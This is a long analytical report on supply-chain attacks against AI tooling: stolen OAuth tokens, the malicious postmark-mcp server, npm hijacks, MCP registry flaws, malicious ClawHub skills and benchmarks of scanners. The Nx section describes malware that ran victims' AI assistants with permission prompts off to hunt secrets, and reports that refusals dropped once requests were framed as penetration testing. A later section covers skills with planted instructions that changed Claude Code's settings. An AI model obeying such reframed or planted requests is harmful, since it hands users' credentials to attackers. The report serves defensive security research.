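Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on August 20, and Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the two products. According to Krebs on Security (2025), the notice did not indicate that anyone had already stolen tokens. A customer who followed it would have cut off the attackers' access to Salesforce but had no reason to check the exported tickets for AWS keys, which still worked. The Record reports that Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about the theft on August 23, six days after the attackers had finished copying its data.

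The first description of the scope was wrong too. When Google made the theft public on August 26, it relayed Salesloft's statement that customers without a Salesforce connection were unaffected. Two days later, Larsen and colleagues corrected this, reporting that the attackers had also used Drift tokens on August 9 to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. According to Krebs on Security, that included tokens for Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. CyberScoop reported that Mandiant had identified one victim that might have been a former Drift customer, but Mandiant had not yet confirmed this.

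This is a reason for customers of a hosting platform to rotate every credential it holds at the first notice, before knowing which ones the attackers took. Doing so takes some work and breaks a few connections, but customers who waited for a precise list in this case lost at least eight days.

Some types of credential were harder to rotate than others. Salesloft managed the OAuth client keys for its customers' connections, and it invalidated all the affected tokens at once by replacing those keys. It could not do this for customers who had connected Drift with an API key, so it had to ask each of them to revoke the key at the service that had issued it. A platform hosting many tool servers with static keys would have the same problem for each user and each service.

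OAuth did not prevent the theft, though, and the attackers had at least ten days to use the tokens. Access tokens that expire within an hour are a weaker safeguard when a supplier stores them in the same place as the refresh tokens that renew them. Drift had both kinds, and Salesloft and Salesforce revoked both.

### A stolen token that did not work

At least one intended victim, Okta, escaped. The company, which sells login services, used Drift with its Salesforce account, and its logs showed failed attempts to get in with a stolen token. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) credits a rule that accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. The token was valid, but the attackers were connecting from an address that wasn't approved. Drift had published the addresses it used, so any customer could have written such a rule for Salesforce. Okta says the main obstacle to using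 these rules everywhere is that many other online services don't offer them.

Okta also recommends DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which ties a token to the program that requested it. The program must sign each request with a secret key that it holds, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. Okta has an interest in recommending DPoP because its own products support it, but the reasoning is sound.

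Address rules and DPoP stop an attacker from using a stolen credential on another machine, but they would have done little against someone with the access the researchers gained at Smithery. The researchers could run commands on the tool servers themselves. An attacker with that access could have sent requests to Brave or any other service from the server's usual address, and could probably have used any signing key the server held. Limiting what each credential can do and how many servers one break-in can reach helps more against such an attacker.

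### What remains unknown about Salesloft

The Smithery attack is easy to analyze because the people who carried it out wrote down every step. The public record of the Salesloft theft has gaps on the most important points. A month after the theft, CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* reported that the company had not explained how the attackers got into GitHub, how they moved from there into Drift's AWS systems, or why the tokens were stored there.

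Salesloft later added a summary of Mandiant's completed investigation, which dates the intrusion from March 22 to September 5. Salesloft took Drift offline on that last day, more than two weeks after it revoked the Salesforce tokens. The secrets copied from environment variables may explain how the attackers reached AWS, but the summary does not make that connection. It also does not explain how they first got into GitHub, so outsiders cannot tell which control would have stopped them at the start.

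Salesloft stopped using personal access tokens for GitHub, replaced secrets it found in its code, reduced privileges and improved its logging. Drift came back online on September 16, at first without many of its connections to other services.

GitGuardian drew the comparison with Salesloft in its October report on Smithery and predicted more attacks on companies that hold other companies' secrets. Within weeks, attackers broke into Gainsight, a supplier of customer-management software, and used its stored tokens to enter customers' Salesforce accounts. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that more than 200 organizations had their tokens exposed. Okta was also a Gainsight customer, and the attackers again failed to get into its systems. A year later, attackers stole session tokens in the Mittwald theft, which involved hosted tool servers.

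## Autumn 2025: the first malicious tool server and the official registry

In September 2025 the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server in real use, an npm package named `postmark-mcp`. The package let AI assistants send email through Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses. This case differs from the Smithery attack, which was research, and from Drift, which was not an MCP server.

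### One added line in an email server

Postmark had put the code of its tool server on GitHub. According to Koi, a developer copied that code and uploaded it to npm under the same name. Postmark later confirmed that it had not released the server on npm itself, so the name was free there.

All but the last of the dates below come from Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*. The last comes from OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages.

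| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 15 | Version 1.0.0 appears on npm |
| September 15 to 17 | Versions up to 1.0.15 work as advertised |
| September 17 | Version 1.0.16 adds the malicious line; 1.0.18, the last release, follows the same day |
| September 25 | The package is gone from npm |
| September 26 | OSV lists the package as malicious from 1.0.16 onward |

The new line sent a blind carbon copy (BCC) of outgoing messages to an extra address that the other recipients could not see. The address was on a domain that seemed to belong to another of the developer's projects. Koi wrote that the server copied every email, but in the code that Snyk published, only one of the two tools that send mail contains the line. Messages built from a Postmark template went out without the extra copy.

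Koi and Postmark both say the developer built trust over 15 clean versions, but by Snyk's dates, those versions were released over two days. Users had little time to judge the package, so they more likely trusted its name.

ThaiCERT reports 1,643 downloads in total. Koi estimated the number of victims from a figure of 1,500 downloads a week. It assumed that 20% of these were in active use, which gives 300 organizations. If each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, the developer would have received 3,000 to 15,000 emails daily. Koi called this a guess, and it is probably too high because it counts every active download as a separate organization, although one team may download a package several times. Download counts also include downloads by automated programs that copy or scan new packages. Koi did not identify any victims.

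### Why tests and approvals would have missed it

The first 15 versions did not contain the malicious line, so testing them would not have found it. A user whose configuration specified no version could receive 1.0.16 the next time the server started, without approving anything. Pinning 1.0.15 would have kept the line out, but someone who first installed the package on September 18 and pinned the newest version would have got the malicious code.

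A test of 1.0.16 could easily have missed the line too. The tool's description and inputs had not changed, so a client that compared hashes of descriptions would have raised no alarm. An approval window would have shown only the recipient, subject and text chosen by the model, because the server added the hidden address afterwards. The server's success message also listed only the visible recipient. To discover the copy, a tester had to compare the code of two versions or check Postmark's records of who received the message.

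The developer did not need to steal a key, either, because the server already sent email with the customer's Postmark token. The attack would have worked just as well with a short-lived token that could only send mail.

Snyk advised companies to block the developer's domain on their networks. That would not have stopped the copies, because Postmark delivered them from its own machines. The tool server only had to contact Postmark, as any legitimate version would.

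Koi found the line because its software flagged a change in the package's behavior between versions. Koi sells this kind of monitoring, but its argument for comparing versions is a good one because only one line of the program had changed.

The developer did not answer Koi's questions and deleted the package from npm. The deletion prevented new installations, but installed copies kept sending mail to the hidden address until users removed them. Snyk told users to replace their Postmark credentials and any password, key or reset link that the emails might have contained.

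### Malicious code through shared dependencies

The malicious code in `postmark-mcp` was in a package that its users had chosen themselves. A week earlier, on September 8, attackers had got malicious code into packages that other tool servers depended on, without the authors of those servers changing anything.

The attackers began with a phishing email to Josh Junon, who maintained several of the most widely used packages on npm. The email used a fake npm website that they had apparently registered two days before, according to Krebs on Security (2025). They logged in to Junon's account, changed its email address to lock him out, and released malicious versions of 18 packages, including `debug` and `chalk`. Together these packages had more than two billion downloads a week.

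Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* explains how this affected MCP. The hijacked packages were indirect dependencies of the official TypeScript SDK, a library for writing tool servers. Take the email server from the first section, and suppose its author built it with that library:

1. The author publishes version 1.0.0. It depends on the library, which depends on other packages, one of which accepts any newer 4.x release of `debug`.
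2. The attackers publish `debug` 4.4.2.
3. An employee starts the assistant, and `npx` downloads the email server along with the newest permitted release of each dependency, including `debug` 4.4.2.
4. The server still calls itself version 1.0.0, but the attackers' code now runs inside it and can read the mail key.

The malicious versions were available for about two hours. The cloud security company Wiz found the code in at least 10% of cloud environments (*Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack*).

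The malicious code probably did nothing on tool servers, because it ran in a web browser and tool servers normally run outside one. Wiz (2025) reports that it redirected cryptocurrency payments, and Harel (2025), in *npm Supply Chain Attack*, found that it did not infect operating systems or files. Stacklok wrote that a "significant percentage" of npm-based servers had been at risk, but gave no count and reported no theft from any of them. A week later another campaign, Shai-Hulud, used npm packages to steal sensitive data and tried to spread itself to more packages. If it had reached a tool server the same way, it would have exposed the server's keys.

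Stacklok recommended pinning dependencies to exact versions. It warned authors that narrow version ranges would not have helped, because the attackers had numbered their releases as minor fixes. Stacklok's own product distributes tool servers as container images, like the Docker images that Smithery built. These images already contain the dependencies, so a user who started one of these servers during the two hours did not fetch new code from npm. Containers also stop a hijacked server from reaching the other files on a laptop, but the server can still reach the mail key.

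### Malware that used the victims' own AI tools

Two weeks before the attack on Junon, other attackers had used npm to steal credentials on a large scale. On August 26 they published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software with about six million installations a week. The project's own account, by Strumpflohner, in *S1ngularity*, traces how they got the publishing token:

1. Nx's GitHub repository ran an automatic check on the title of every change that outsiders proposed. The check handled the title unsafely, so any commands in the title ran with access to the repository.
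2. An attacker proposed a change whose title contained commands. These obtained a GitHub token that could modify the repository.
3. With that token, the attacker started the project's publishing job but substituted a different script. The job had access to Nx's npm token, and the script sent the token to the attacker.
4. The attacker used the npm token to publish malicious versions directly, without going through the project's build.

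npm removed the packages after four hours. Nx's genuine releases carried provenance attestations and the malicious ones did not, which is how the team knew that they had not come from its build system. But npm lets users install packages that have no attestation, so the missing signatures protected nobody.

On installation, a script collected environment variables, GitHub tokens and npm tokens, then posted them in a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account. It also looked for the command-line AI assistants Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. The script started them with options that turn off permission prompts and asked them, in ordinary English, to list files that might be worth stealing. All three requests mentioned `.env` files, the recommended place to keep keys for nearly half of the tool servers in Oliveira and Fiser's study.

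Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* used leaked data from over a thousand cases to measure how well this worked. About half of the victims had at least one of the assistants. Claude refused in almost a quarter of its sessions, and the assistants refused more often after the attacker began describing the task as penetration testing (an authorized security test). Many of the remaining searches covered only Nx's own folder.

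The AI search led to stolen data in under a quarter of cases, and the 20,000 stolen files contained fewer than 100 valid secrets. Conventional code caused most of the damage. Over 1,700 users had secrets exposed, and researchers verified more than 2,000 of those secrets. Today's models are much better at this kind of search than the assistants of August 2025, so a repeat attack could find more unless the models also refuse more often.

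Nearly 90% of the stolen GitHub tokens were still valid on the morning of August 28, more than a day after GitHub had taken down the public repositories. An attacker used such tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public. GitHub then revoked tokens in bulk, which left about 5% valid. When Wiz published its analysis, over 40% of the stolen npm tokens (nearly 100) still worked. Each might have let a thief publish a malicious version of another package.

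Nx connected npm directly to its build system, so it no longer keeps a publishing token that someone could steal. It also now requires a person to approve each release.

### What the official registry checks

The official MCP Registry opened on the day of the attack on Junon's packages. According to Model Context Protocol, the project began in February 2025, when MCP's creators asked the teams behind the directory PulseMCP and the AI agent Goose to help build a central index. They mainly wanted to make servers easier to find. *MCP Community Begins Work on Official MCP Metaregistry* (Gooding, 2025) quotes Mahesh Murag of Anthropic, who imagined an agent that searches the registry for an official server, installs it and carries out the user's task. Such an agent would have to judge by itself which server was official.

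Each registry entry is a short file called `server.json` that contains the server's name and description, its package or network address, and the arguments and environment variables needed to start it. The registry accepts only servers that the public can install or reach, although their source code may be private. Packages may come only from certain repositories, according to Glama's copy of the official reference, *Official MCP Registry Server.json Requirements* (2026).

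A publisher can prove control of a name in two ways, which Model Context Protocol describes in its authentication guide.

To publish with a GitHub account, the publisher logs in to GitHub and enters a code displayed by the registry's publishing program. They may then use names that begin with `io.github.` followed by their username. To publish under an organization's name, they must be an Owner of that organization on GitHub. Ordinary membership used to be enough, so any member could replace the organization's entries.

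To log in with a domain, the publisher generates a public key and a matching secret key, then puts the public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website. The publishing program signs the current time with the secret key, and the registry checks the signature. If the DNS records contain several public keys, the registry tries them all. Someone who has stolen an old secret key could therefore keep logging in until the domain's owner deletes the matching record.

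The registry must also connect the server's name to the package. For a container image, Model Context Protocol requires the author to put the server's name in a label on the image, so that a stranger cannot list the image as their own. A flaw disclosed in May 2026 caused the registry to skip this check whenever the image store rejected its request because it had sent too many, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-45781 Detail*. GitLab notes that this could happen without an attacker, because the image store Docker Hub often limits busy users. Version 1.7.9 of the registry's software fixed the flaw.

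releasealert.dev's *modelcontextprotocol/registry* describes another flaw, fixed in version 1.7.6. When an author published automatically from GitHub, the login token that GitHub issued for one registry also worked at any other registry running the same software. The operator of a hostile private registry could have reused an author's token to publish under that author's name in the official one.

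The registry does not check a server's code or behavior before listing it, so its maintainers act on reports. Under the Model Context Protocol's moderation policy, they remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but servers with security vulnerabilities may stay. The policy advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation", because the project depends on its community and has little capacity to check entries.

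The developer of `postmark-mcp` could have passed the registry's ownership checks with his own GitHub and npm accounts. The entry would have violated the registry's terms, which ban malware and false suggestions of affiliation with another company, but somebody would have had to notice the violation and report it.

After a report, the maintainers mark the server's entry as "deleted", but its data normally remains available, and each marketplace decides whether to drop the server. The maintainers expect marketplaces to fetch updates about once an hour, so a malicious server can stay listed for an hour or more. In *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, a member of the team behind the NuGet package repository asked the maintainers how quickly marketplaces would learn of a removal. Removing a server from a marketplace does not uninstall it from users' machines.

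In late November 2026, the registry's documentation still described it as a preview.

### Names, links and tokens in the older registries

The official registry's ownership rules address weaknesses that Xiaofan Li and Xing Gao of the University of Delaware measured in older registries. For their study, *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, they collected 67,057 entries from mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store, PulseMCP, Smithery and npm in June and July 2025, before the official registry opened.

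Li and Gao found 833 vulnerable servers among the roughly 31,000 entries they could analyze, a rate of about 2.7%. They scanned only the first four registries, not all 67,057 servers. A server counted as vulnerable if an input supplied by the model could reach a dangerous operation, such as running code, without any check. They examined 41 of these servers by hand and confirmed that 37 were vulnerable. Some entries linked to the same project, so there may be fewer than 833 distinct servers. Another 18 had suspicious descriptions, but most of those were demonstrations.

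Like the earlier studies, this one found many careless authors and very few hostile ones. Its results on names and ownership matter more here because they concern ways an attacker could take the place of an honest author.

One way is to add a familiar word to a known name, which Li and Gao call affix-squatting. If the real package is `example-mcp`, an attacker publishes `example-mcp-server`. Li and Gao found 408 groups of npm packages whose names differed only in such additions, and in 80.6% of the groups the packages had different maintainers. Most of these packages may well be legitimate, but users cannot tell from the name which one is official. In June 2026, OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) recorded a malicious package called `mcp-server-postgres`, which imitated the official server for the Postgres database.

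Attackers can also take over abandoned links. Most entries in the older registries pointed to a GitHub project. If the author deletes their GitHub account, anyone can register the username after 90 days and create a project with the old name. The registry's link then leads to the new owner's code. Li and Gao found 212 entries open to this attack. Another 304 belonged to authors who had renamed their accounts. GitHub forwards visitors from the old name to the new one until somebody registers the old name and recreates the project.

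The official registry's check only partly solves this problem, because it confirms who controls a GitHub username today but not whether that person published the earlier versions. Under the documented rules, someone who registers an abandoned username could also publish under the matching `io.github` name.

The most direct route was a leaked token. The site mcp.so let authors add a sample configuration to their entries and offered a template with a field for a GitHub token, which some authors misunderstood and filled in with their own. Among 5,659 configurations, Li and Gao found nine GitHub tokens, five of which still worked in July 2025. An attacker could have used them to change the authors' code at its source, and every registry that linked to the project would have led users to the altered version. The researchers reported the tokens to mcp.so and received no reply, but a later search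 found only one token, which had expired.

Tool names can also collide inside the client. When two servers both offered a tool called `send_email`, Cursor ran the one whose server came first in its configuration file, even if the model had chosen the other. A user could therefore pick a trustworthy email server and have a different one send the message. Cursor classified this as a functional problem rather than a security flaw.

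### An open index or review before listing

The registry's maintainers chose to build an open index that verifies server names and to leave vetting to others. In May 2025 one of them, Tadas Antanavicius, said they would postpone their own code scanning and defenses against tool poisoning until after the first release. Gooding reports that they wanted to focus first on helping people find servers.

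The work of reviewing every version is a strong argument for this choice. By August 2026, Kraishan's collection of the official registry contained 72,606 version records, more than 200 for each day since the launch. If a person spent an hour on each, the registry would need about 27 reviewers working eight hours every day of the year. Reviewing only the first version of each server would take less than a third of the work, but it would have missed the line in `postmark-mcp`.

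Review also delays fixes. After the September 8 attack, Stacklok urged the maintainers of npm-based tool servers to publish fresh versions, even if they thought they were unaffected. If review had been mandatory, all these releases would have joined the queue at once, and users would have waited for them.

A "reviewed" label could also give false assurance. If users mistake a listing for vetting, as Errico and colleagues feared, they would rely on the label even more. A server that earned it with version 1.0.15 might still display it after 1.0.16, and a hosted server's label could be out of date within an hour.

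Supporters of review reply that users are even less able to check. Koi argues that nobody can predict which developer will turn malicious, so companies need a checkpoint that examines updates and requires approval for packages that handle email or databases. One competent review could also replace work that thousands of users would otherwise have to do themselves and would probably skip.

Their best evidence is the case of `postmark-mcp`, where scanning was left to a package repository. npm offered the malicious versions for about eight days. An outside company found the problem, and the developer himself deleted the package. In such a case, the official registry could have delegated scanning to npm and still listed the server.

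Open publication also produces many poor entries. *Improving the quality of server entries published to the Official MCP Registry* found that about half of the servers had no configuration data and only about a third of the rest produced a valid setup. SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries* also criticizes unchecked and duplicate entries. Stricter automatic checks would be easy to add and would help with these problems, but they would not detect a well-formed entry for a malicious server.

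Stacklok scores the servers in its own registry against published criteria, sets minimum thresholds for measures such as stars and the number of maintainers, uses human judgment for some questions and repeats the automated checks regularly. Such thresholds would probably have excluded a package as new as `postmark-mcp` without anyone reading its code, but they would also exclude an honest author's new server. Docker, which makes container software, also runs a reviewed catalogue. Koi and Stacklok both sell products based on vetting, so they have a commercial interest in this side of the dispute.

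The methods differ in which attacks they would stop:

| Attack | Proof of name | Review of the first version | Review of every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line added later, as in `postmark-mcp` | No | Only if the reviewer rejects a stranger's use of Postmark's name | Yes, if the reviewer compares versions |
| A hijacked dependency, as on September 8 | No | No | No, because the server's own version did not change |
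| A look-alike name | Only if the user recognizes the publisher's account | Yes, if the reviewer checks who is behind the package | Yes, on the same condition |
| A re-registered GitHub account | No | No | Yes, if the reviewer finds the malicious code |

Reviewers could close the gap in the second row by approving a server together with exact copies of its dependencies, as a container image allows. They would then have to approve a new image for every security fix to a dependency, which would add to the work and delay. Automated scanners reduce the work of review but miss some attacks and raise false alarms.

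The registry's maintainers intended the open index to coexist with reviewed marketplaces. Their documentation directs client developers to marketplaces instead of the registry, so that somebody can add checks before a server reaches a user. The registry does not require marketplaces to add checks, and a marketplace that copies every entry without checking it protects users no more than the open index does.

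## 2026: malicious skills and look-alike servers, and the limits of scanning

Early in 2026, attackers uploaded hundreds of malicious skills to ClawHub, an open marketplace with almost no review. ClawHub distributes skills for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs commands, edits files and uses its owner's accounts. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub, according to *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy.

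Antiy dates the first malicious skill to January 27. On January 31, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) made the attack public the next day. Koi had also found `postmark-mcp`.

### A fake prerequisite

Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 malicious. It attributed 335 of these to a single campaign, which worked like this:

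1. The user installs a skill for some ordinary task, such as summarizing YouTube videos or tracking a cryptocurrency wallet. The documentation looks professional. Antiy found manuals of 500 to 700 lines.
2. A section headed "Prerequisites" claims that the skill needs a helper program, for example one called `openclaw-agent`.
3. On Windows, the user downloads the program from GitHub as a ZIP file and opens it with a password from the instructions. The password keeps antivirus software from looking inside the file.
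4. On macOS, the user copies a command from a web page into the Terminal. The command displays an official-looking address, then decodes a second, hidden command that downloads the malware.
5. The malware runs with the user's permissions. On macOS it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can get for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys, documents and cryptocurrency wallets.

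According to Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory*, the macOS script also removed the mark the system puts on downloaded files, which bypassed the built-in check on unknown programs. Bitdefender also describes a variation in which the agent showed the user a fake error message and offered the command as the fix.

These skills needed to contain only directions for getting the malware, not the malware itself. The malware searched the whole computer, so it stole far more than the keys a user might have given the skill. Running the agent in a sandbox would not have protected anyone who pasted the command into their own Terminal.

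Antiy thinks the trick worked because AI tool users are accustomed to installing extra components. Many OpenClaw users were engineers who would have distrusted a program that arrived by email, but they were less careful with what looked like a normal step in setting up software.

A few skills worked differently. One, `rankaj`, reported the weather but also sent the attacker the contents of OpenClaw's `.env` file, which holds keys for paid AI services. Two others searched markets on the betting site Polymarket as promised, but one line of code, around line 180, gave the attacker remote control of the computer whenever the user ran a search. Koi suggests that the attacker put it there because reviewers tend to focus on installation scripts.

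### How many malicious skills there were

Published counts range from 341 to 1,184, mainly because they cover different dates and different sets of skills.

| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Malicious skills | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1 | Koi | 341 | The 2,857 skills then on ClawHub |
| Early February | Bitdefender | Almost 900 | Nearly 20% of the packages on ClawHub |
| February 5 | Antiy | At least 1,184 | Every malicious package in ClawHub's history, including removed ones |
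| February 16 | Koi | 824 | Koi's findings to date, as ClawHub passed 10,700 skills |

Antiy's count is eleven days older than Koi's second count but higher, because it includes packages that ClawHub had already removed. Koi's second count is more than double its first, but the malicious share fell from 12% to under 8% because ClawHub almost quadrupled in size. Bitdefender's figure is approximate. The same advisory gives "more than 800" elsewhere, and Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, quotes Bitdefender's share as about 17%.

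A few attackers uploaded many of the malicious skills. Antiy traced the 1,184 packages it identified to twelve accounts, two of which had uploaded 1,067 of them. Bitdefender saw one account publish a new malicious skill every few minutes. A limit on uploads per account would have slowed this down considerably, with little effect on honest authors.

The minimum account age did little to stop attackers, who could wait a week. Bitdefender also suspects that some of the 14 accounts it identified belonged to real developers whose logins the attackers had stolen. One account dated from 2016 and had published harmless skills as well as malicious ones.

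Nobody has published a reliable number of victims. Sixty malicious packages still available when Antiy wrote its report had been downloaded 14,285 times in total, but a downloaded package harmed a user only if somebody then followed its instructions.

### Removal and its limits

By February 3, OpenClaw's developers had removed many of the skills by hand. They also added a report button, and ClawHub automatically hid any skill that three different users reported. Antiy considered these measures necessary but far from sufficient, and called for automated analysis and a permanent response team.

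PolySwarm, a malware-analysis company, reported later that month that the attackers had adapted and begun posting their instructions in comments on ClawHub. By June, ClawHub no longer displayed comments, though it is unclear whether the attackers' comments were the reason. Koi's second count included skills that pretended to be security scanners.

Removing a skill from the marketplace also does not remove copies elsewhere. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports finding copies of `clawhub1`, one of the malicious skills on Koi's list, in another project's public code. Attackers also continued to target skills. Li and colleagues cite a July 2026 campaign that collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and package-publishing tokens from developers' computers and build systems. It reached more than 1.7 million installations before it was disrupted.

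### Look-alike tool servers

Attackers also used familiar names to spread malware through tool servers and code editors. In February 2026, look-alike tool servers delivered SmartLoader, a program that installs other malware. In November, a malicious extension in Cursor's marketplace used the name of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The same month, the security company Apiiro reported an attack called MIOU, in which malware ran as soon as a tool server started.

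Code at the start of a local tool server runs as soon as the client launches it, so an attacker who gets someone to install the server does not need a fake prerequisite. The malware can copy the user's keys before an approval window for a tool call appears, or without one ever appearing if no tool is called.

Refusing such a server is useful only before it first starts. A command like `npx -y` downloads and starts the server in one step, so the refusal has to come before the download. The official MCP Registry does not examine the code and few users will, so automatic scanners are the obvious way to check it.

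### Scanners against known malicious skills

Most of the evidence on how well scanners work comes from skills. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 703 real malicious skills from ClawHub and related sites, and two researchers checked each one by hand. The attack used a fake prerequisite in 607 skills (86.3%), and two accounts had published 81% of the collection, so a scanner could do well on it by recognizing a single trick.

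To get more variety, Guo and colleagues used a language model to turn harmless skills into malicious ones by adding attacks to the code, the instructions or both. An AI agent then ran each skill in an isolated container. The researchers kept 3,214 skills in which they observed the intended attack or, for some hidden instructions, saw the agent recognize and refuse it. Another 27 samples from scanners' own test files brought the total to 3,944 malicious skills. The researchers compared these with 4,000 of ClawHub's most-downloaded skills, which they assumed were harmless.

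Here are the results for eight of the twelve scanner configurations they tested:

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged, of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 98.4% | 937 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 86.6% | 620 |
| SkillScan-Security | 84.0% | 2,542 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, fixed rules only | 35.6% | 384 |
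| Sentry Skill Scanner, fixed rules only | 28.7% | 548 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 |

Scanners that use a language model read a skill's instructions and code together, so they can flag mismatches such as a weather tool that opens a password file. They also raise many false alarms, because legitimate skills often install helper programs or ask for tokens. This test used small models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, and today's best models would probably make fewer mistakes.

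VirusTotal passes files to dozens of antivirus engines, which mostly look for known malware. It almost never flagged a harmless skill but missed nearly four-fifths of the malicious ones. But on the 703 real skills alone, it caught 87.9%, more than most of the other scanners. Most of these skills deliver known malware, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those, but it caught only three of the 33 that stole credentials directly.

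Even the 87.9% probably overstates what VirusTotal would have caught on the day the skills appeared. Security companies published details of ClawHavoc in February, so antivirus companies had time to add detections for the files before the test. The four false alarms also understate how often VirusTotal flags harmless skills, because the harmless skills in the test had already passed ClawHub's screening, which uses VirusTotal.

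Attacks written in plain English were harder to detect than malicious code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of attacks in code but only 74.8% of those that relied on instructions alone. Such attacks were rare among the real skills. Twelve of the 703 tried to change how the agent itself behaved. One of them, `project-init`, altered Claude Code's settings so that every later session downloaded and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

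### Three scanners on one marketplace

ClawHub now scans every skill with several tools. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them on 67,453 skills that were public on May 31. The researchers work for OpenClaw's foundation and for NVIDIA, the chip company that makes one of the scanners, SkillSpector. SkillSpector checks what a skill's instructions would allow an agent to do. The other two are VirusTotal and a program that searches for risky patterns, such as dangerous commands or exposed keys.

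At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, more than half of the marketplace. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. All three flagged 468 skills, which is 0.69% of the marketplace and 1.31% of the flagged skills. Any two scanners agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

The 81.9% figure is less alarming than it sounds because most of it comes from SkillSpector, which flagged almost half of all skills and accounts for 26,527 of the 29,153 skills flagged by only one scanner. Its flags mean that something could go wrong, not that a skill is malicious. For example, one skill used the user's login session to copy their meeting notes to their computer. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but ClawHub rated it clean because the skill openly described what it did.

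ClawHub uses a language model to combine the scanners' results with information about the skill and its publisher. The model rated 41,743 skills clean, 25,504 suspicious and 206 malicious. Of the malicious group, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. Another 50 had no flag from any of the three scanners. Koc and colleagues warn that the model's ratings are automatic and may be wrong, so the ratings can't show which scanner was right about a given skill.

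Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, compared scanner results with human judgment. Two people with experience in software security read 180 ClawHub skills without seeing these results and decided which ones needed a closer look. Of the skills they selected, a scanner that uses a language model had flagged 61%, VirusTotal 25% and a pattern scanner 22%. They also selected 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

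"Needs a closer look" is a much broader category than "malicious" and includes concerns about privacy or money. The sample was also drawn from 276 skills whose files exactly matched an archive from March, so the percentages may not apply to the whole marketplace. Still, a clean result from all three scanners is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

Users can't rely on one another's reviews instead. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of ClawHub's skills had neither a star nor a comment.

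### What a scan leaves out

A skill may be harmless on its own but depend on something that isn't. Jia and colleagues traced the dependencies of 1.43 million skills, which can include other skills, software packages and MCP servers. Of the dependencies on potentially vulnerable MCP servers, 93% were indirect, so someone who inspected only the skill they were installing would not have seen them. Skill authors often mention these dependencies only in the instructions, which ordinary tools for listing dependencies don't check.

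Another approach is to run the skill and watch what it does. In *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) report that methods that only read the text or look for known signatures missed up to 89% of malicious skills. Their system has a language model read each skill, then runs the suspicious ones in a sandbox and records every command, file change and network connection.

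The recording gives a reviewer much better evidence than a risk score does. But a skill reaches the sandbox only after the language model and a marketplace scanner have both flagged it, so the sandbox can't catch anything that either of them missed. An agent in a sandbox may also never make the request that sets off the attack. The Polymarket skills, for example, did nothing harmful until somebody searched for a market.

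Hossain and colleagues also write that ClawHavoc got past ClawHub's official vetting tools. Antiy's account from the time describes almost no vetting, so the campaign is better evidence of what happens without scanning than of scanners failing. Unit 42's *OpenClaw’s Skill Marketplace and the Emerging AI Supply Chain Threat* reports more recent malicious skills that did bypass automated scanners and installed credential stealers.

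### Automatic blocking and human review

Even a fairly accurate scanner makes many mistakes when most skills are harmless. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills, 500 of them malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 450 malicious skills and 475 harmless ones, and misses 50 malicious ones.

The table compares this imaginary scanner with two real ones, assuming that they performed as they did in Guo and colleagues' test:

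| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The imaginary scanner | 450 | 50 | 475 |
| Sentry, with a language model | 492 | 8 | 2,225 |
| VirusTotal | 108 | 392 | 10 |

If the marketplace automatically blocked everything the imaginary scanner flagged, more than half of the blocked skills would be harmless. With Sentry's scanner, over four-fifths would be. The marketplace would need a way for authors to appeal, and it would probably face pressure to make the scanner less strict. Automatic blocking makes more sense with a scanner like VirusTotal, which rarely flags a harmless skill, but it would leave most malicious skills online.

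Human review reduces the harm from false alarms. Reviewers would have to read 925 skills instead of 10,000, and could release the 475 harmless ones. At an hour per skill, this would still take 925 hours. Reviewers would not see the 50 malicious skills the scanner missed, which would appear in the marketplace as having passed a security check.

When malicious skills are rarer, a larger share of the skills a scanner flags are false alarms. If only 50 of the 10,000 were malicious, the same scanner would catch 45 of them and flag about 498 harmless skills, or 11 false alarms for each real find. With that many false alarms, reviewers may stop reading carefully. Koc and colleagues cite research in which software engineers routinely ignored scanning tools' warnings.

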